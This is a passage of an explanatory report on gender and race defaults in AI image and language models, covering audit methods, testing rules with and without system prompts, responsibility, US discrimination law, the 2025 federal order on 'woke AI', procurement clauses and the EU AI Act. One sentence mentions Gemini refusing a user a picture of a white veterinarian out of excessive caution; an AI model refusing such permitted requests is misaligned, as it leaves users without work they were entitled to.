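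Next, the researchers generated pictures for 146 professions without mentioning identity, and matched each picture to the cluster it resembled most. Suppose one cluster consists mainly of reference pictures whose prompts included "Black" and "woman", and that 6% of the pictures of social workers match it but none of the pictures of scientists do. The researchers can report that difference without deciding any figure's race or gender. Because the clusters reflect gender and ethnicity together, the researchers can also detect that Black women are missing from a job even when Black men and white women both appear in it.

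The method still depends on categories chosen in advance, because the researchers selected the identity terms, mostly from the US census. The network has also learned biases. If an image model draws "a non-binary person" as a stereotype, the reference pictures will contain that stereotype too. Clusters also aren't census categories, so researchers can't directly compare a cluster's share of the pictures with employment figures.

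For that comparison, Luccioni and colleagues captioned the pictures automatically and counted words such as "man" and "woman". On average, 30% of the captions with such words referred to women, and for DALL·E 2 the figure was 20%. In US statistics, women made up 47% of the same professions. The captioning program used a gendered word for almost 98% of the pictures, but another program used one for only 46% when asked for the word that best described the person's appearance. Much of the apparent certainty about gender therefore came from the captioning program.

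### Testing with and without the rule

Whether a model passes depends on the baseline, how far from it the result may fall, and the number of pictures tested. Smith and colleagues found that many audits set a target without specifying how close to it a model must come. Suppose a tester requires women's share of scientists to be within 10 points of 48%, with the whole 95% confidence interval inside that range. With 100 pictures, the margin of error is 9.8 points, so a model would pass only if exactly 48 of its scientists were women. With 1,000 pictures, it would pass with any result from about 41% to 55%.

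A model could pass this test because of a rule that works only for the tested wording. Developers should therefore test the model with its system prompt and prompt rewriting on and off, using both job titles and descriptions of the job. For example, one of Klassert and colleagues' prompts replaces "an accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". The following results for scientists are invented.

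| | "A scientist" | "A person who runs experiments for a living" |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% women | 12% women |
| Model with its system prompt and rewriting | 48% women | 14% women |

A tester who tried only the finished product with the job title would find that its outputs matched the workforce exactly. The other three results show that the model still has its old default and that the rule rarely applies unless the prompt uses the word "scientist". An overall average could also hide this. If 80% of users typed the job title and 20% typed the description, women would make up about 41% of the scientists shown. That is within 10 points of the target, even though 86% of the scientists shown to users who typed the description would be men.

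The test should also include prompts that the rule should not affect, such as "a male scientist" or "a physicist at a German university in 1900". If the finished product gives less accurate results for these than the model alone, the rule is too broad. Developers should repeat the comparison whenever they change the model, the system prompt or the rewriter, since a new model may respond differently to the same instruction.

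## Does the origin of a pattern change who is responsible for it?

A fairness test can show that a product draws too few women as scientists by some standard, but not who is responsible for it. Suppose two companies sell image generators that draw men for 95% of CEO prompts. At the first, a manager had the prompt-rewriting software set to favor men. At the second, the model learned the pattern from old photographs, and the company measured it and released the model anyway. Most people would probably judge the first company more harshly, even though both products draw men equally often.

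### Blame, honesty and repair

Intent is one reason to judge the two cases differently. The manager wanted men in the pictures, and others can demand the reasons and reject them, but nobody at the second company had that aim. The cases may also differ in honesty towards users. DALL·E 2's hidden words gave users pictures of something they had not typed, whereas a model with an inherited default at least responds to the user's own words.

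The origin of a pattern also affects who can fix it. An operator can delete a line from a system prompt in minutes, but an inherited pattern may sit in a model that another company trained. Businesses made this argument in 2026 about a draft contract clause for AI sold to the US government. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a coalition of contractors that said they "can only be responsible for matters within their control". Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, objected to answering for models it doesn't control. Nvidia objected to placing duties on publishers of open models who never handle government data. If both objections succeed, nobody will be responsible. A platform company can't retrain someone else's model, but it chooses which models to offer and can test them first.

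The opposing argument is that a pattern affects people the same way whatever its cause. A girl who wants pictures of engineers for a school project still gets only men. A user whom Gemini refused a picture of a white veterinarian still has no picture, whether a rule or excessive caution was to blame. Releasing a product with a known default is also a choice. OpenAI knew of one in March 2025, when it published that GPT-4o's image generator showed men 79% of the time for prompts about individuals.

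Both arguments can be right, because they partly concern different things. One is about intent, which affects how much to blame a company for what it did, and the other is about control, which affects who can change the product. An inherited pattern can still do harm regardless of either.

### Bias without a biased rule

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that a company's product can be biased even if nobody wrote a biased rule. Her example is a program that predicts from people's ages whether they are good with computers. Its data list the ages of people whom someone has already labelled "good" or "bad". Given a new person, the program finds the five people closest in age and picks the label that most of them have. If most of the older people in the data are labelled "bad", the program will label an older newcomer "bad" as well.

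The pattern isn't written in any line of the program, just as it wasn't in the training code for the CEO pictures. The program contains only a distance calculation and a vote, but it behaves as if it had a rule that older people are bad with computers. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit" and thinks people can have them too. In one example, two colleagues help the elderly Jan join a video call, and Johnson counts both as biased. One helps because he believes that old people can't use computers. The other sincerely rejects that belief and may be helping because Jan resembles people she has helped before.

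Deleting the sensitive feature may not help. Without ages, the program could use how much each person trusts Fox News, whose typical viewer is in their sixties, and reach similar results. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem and gives the example of a philosophy hiring committee that hides applicants' names and counts their publications. Women make up about a quarter of the field's faculty but write about 14 to 16% of its published papers, so the neutral count puts them at a disadvantage. Ignoring publications might make it harder to find the best candidates by the usual standards, but past exclusion helped to shape those standards. No algorithm can settle that conflict, so people have to decide what to give up.

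Johnson uses "bias" for any assumption that lets a person or program go beyond the evidence, including a robot's assumption that light comes from above. Defaulting to male CEOs is a bias in that sense, but that doesn't mean anyone did wrong. She accepts that theories of blame may give good reasons to treat human and machine biases differently.

Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, objects that Johnson considers only biased data, when an algorithm's design can also be at fault. For responsibility, it matters more that locating a bias doesn't settle who is answerable for it. An unbalanced dataset isn't enough to tell whether its collectors were careless, and well-meaning programmers can still produce a biased model.

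Stinson gives the example of school boards around Toronto, which in the 2020–21 school year assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order before they had hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two extra weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order isn't a rule about ethnicity, and the data were correct, but the boards could have chosen another order.

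Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about. This distinction suits inherited defaults better than asking only whether they were intended. A developer who had never counted the people in its model's pictures might have had an excuse in 2021, but has much less of one after years of published audits. A developer who counts and then releases the model knows the risk. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on the use, since a lopsided set of pictures matters more in a recruitment campaign than in one person's slides. A developer can therefore be blameless for a model at one time and negligent or reckless for the same model at another.

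### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law has separated intended from unintended discrimination for more than fifty years. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, or treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the law also covers disparate impact, in which a neutral requirement excludes one group much more than another and the employer can't justify it. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

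Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an employer ranks them with software. If the employer tells the software to deduct points from women, that is disparate treatment. Suppose instead that the software rewards unbroken employment and selects 50 men and 30 women. Women's selection rate is 60% of men's, well below the 80% rule of thumb in federal guidelines adopted in 1978. The applicants don't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude women. The employer would then have to show that unbroken employment is job-related and a business necessity. Even if it succeeds, the applicants can win by identifying an equally useful method that excludes fewer women and that the employer refused to adopt.

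US law distinguishes knowing about an effect from intending it. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The state knew that the preference would exclude women, but the Supreme Court held that unconstitutional discrimination requires a policy chosen at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, a company that knowingly releases a model with an inherited default hasn't discriminated intentionally.

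Correcting an imbalance can count as disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had kept the results. Keeping them would also have been a decision, but the law would have judged it by a different test.

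A generated picture usually falls under neither kind of discrimination. Discrimination laws govern decisions such as hiring, lending and renting, and no real person is chosen or turned down when a model generates the hundred CEOs. How a picture is used can change this. US housing law forbids advertisements that indicate a racial preference, and in 1991 a federal appeals court let a case go ahead against *The New York Times* over housing advertisements that allegedly showed almost only white models. A landlord who filled a brochure with generated pictures of white families might face a similar claim.

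Disparate impact is still law, although an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. A president can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed disparate-impact claims in July 2024 against a supplier of hiring software, so responsibility may reach beyond the employer. States can also go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as proxies for protected groups. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which could affect such rules.

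### The US order on "woke AI"

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed in July, makes intent central. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

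The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. The order says developers had trained the model to put DEI ahead of accuracy, whereas Google blamed Gemini's historical errors on a failure to make exceptions. Although this example concerns pictures, the order's requirements concern text, because it defines a language model as one that produces "natural-language responses".

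Only the second principle depends on intent. If a model stated that almost all US scientists are men, it would violate the first principle even if the mistake came from old books. But if it wrote 100 stories about CEOs and made all of them men, neither principle would clearly apply, since the user asked for no facts and nobody encoded a judgment. A developer's attempt to balance the stories is more likely to violate the order, which lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI.

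Supporters think this difference is justified because hidden rules let a developer's politics alter the results users asked for. The American Bazaar quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called the results "100% intentional" and said that large teams write and encode such policies. He also described an instruction that everybody has to be Black. That goes well beyond what Google admitted, but he was right that companies write rules about who appears. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the president's AI adviser David Sacks, who helped design the order, said its aim was a standard of accuracy and truthfulness. The order covers only government purchases, and any buyer can ask for accurate history.

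Critics answer that models were never neutral. One critic quoted in The American Bazaar says that they reflect "all the contradictions and biases in human language". If so, an order that targets deliberate changes would protect whatever the data happened to contain. A Brookings commentary questions what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. The order's two principles can also conflict. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into AI, but a truthful answer about hiring research may have to discuss both.

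### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) puts the order into effect. This memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- model, system or data cards
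- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask for system prompts, details of filters, training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask a reseller what changes the reseller made to another company's model. The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can, and extends the guidance to image generators only "where practicable".

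The required documents will rarely show whether a default is inherited. Recent model cards for image models omit who appears by default, and even a system prompt can't show a balance trained into the weights. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff a letter on the subject in May. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon followed on 20 October with template contract language and a reminder that compliance is mandatory. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so someone who objects to a model's portrayals can't sue under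 it.

### Can anyone apply an "intentional" standard?

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, tried to turn the standard into a contract clause. Under its June 2026 draft, contractors must not "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgements", including through their choice of training data. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, replied that this would put virtually every language model in violation, because every developer selects data deliberately.

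That objection goes too far. The draft's wording seems to forbid only choosing data in order to embed a political judgment, and a developer can choose data deliberately for other reasons, such as saving computing time or removing duplicates. The association's other objection is more convincing. A small company that builds on another developer's open-weight model can't certify why that developer chose its data. Even the original developer might struggle to do so, since hundreds of people can influence a dataset for different reasons.

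The standard is also hard to apply when a developer knows about a default. Suppose a language model makes 95% of the CEOs in its stories men. The table lists what its developer might do and gives a plausible reading of the order's neutrality principle for each option.

| Developer's decision | Plausible result under the neutrality principle |
|---|---|
| Never counts who appears | No violation |
| Counts, and releases the model unchanged | No violation, unless knowledge counts as intent |
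| Adds stories until the shares match the workforce | Depends on whether the aim was accuracy or ideology |
| Secretly instructs the model to use equal shares | Violation, if equal shares are an ideological judgment |
| Publishes the same instruction | Probably allowed, since users can find it |

If intent requires a purpose, as in *Feeney*, an agency can apply the standard to a written instruction but not to the inherited 95%. If knowledge is enough, only the second developer has the required intent, which gives companies a reason to avoid counting. A negligence standard would remove that reason because it also covers what a developer should have known.

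The last two rows differ only in disclosure. The order lets vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by publishing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. In practice, the neutrality principle may therefore restrict secret rules more than published ones. That fits the argument from honesty better than a ban on correcting defaults would. A published rule that produced false history could still violate the truth-seeking principle.

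The version GSA issued in the autumn no longer bans embedding such judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to put accuracy and objectivity first. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in the outputs. The government can test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. These terms apply to inherited patterns as well as to written rules. The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

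*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, as saying the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But the order still binds the agencies that use the clause. Testing outputs avoids the problem of proving intent, but someone still has to decide what counts as ideological. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. A supporter of the order could fairly answer that "bias" has the same problem, as the choice of a baseline for scientists shows.

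### The European duty to examine data

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers to look for inherited patterns in some systems. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including those that employers use to select applicants. Providers must examine the training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The duty doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the bias, so a provider couldn't defend an unexamined hiring model by saying it had only learned from old decisions.

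A general image generator isn't high-risk merely because it draws men as CEOs, so this duty doesn't usually apply to the hundred portraits. The duty also doesn't require equal shares of men and women in the data. Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

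A company that sells the same language model in Europe and to the US government could face questions about the same correction from European and US officials. Under the budget office's memo, US agencies can also request details of any changes a developer made to comply with another government's rules. If a developer rebalanced its hiring data to satisfy Article 10, it might have to report that change to a US agency, which would decide whether it was a repair or an ideological judgment.
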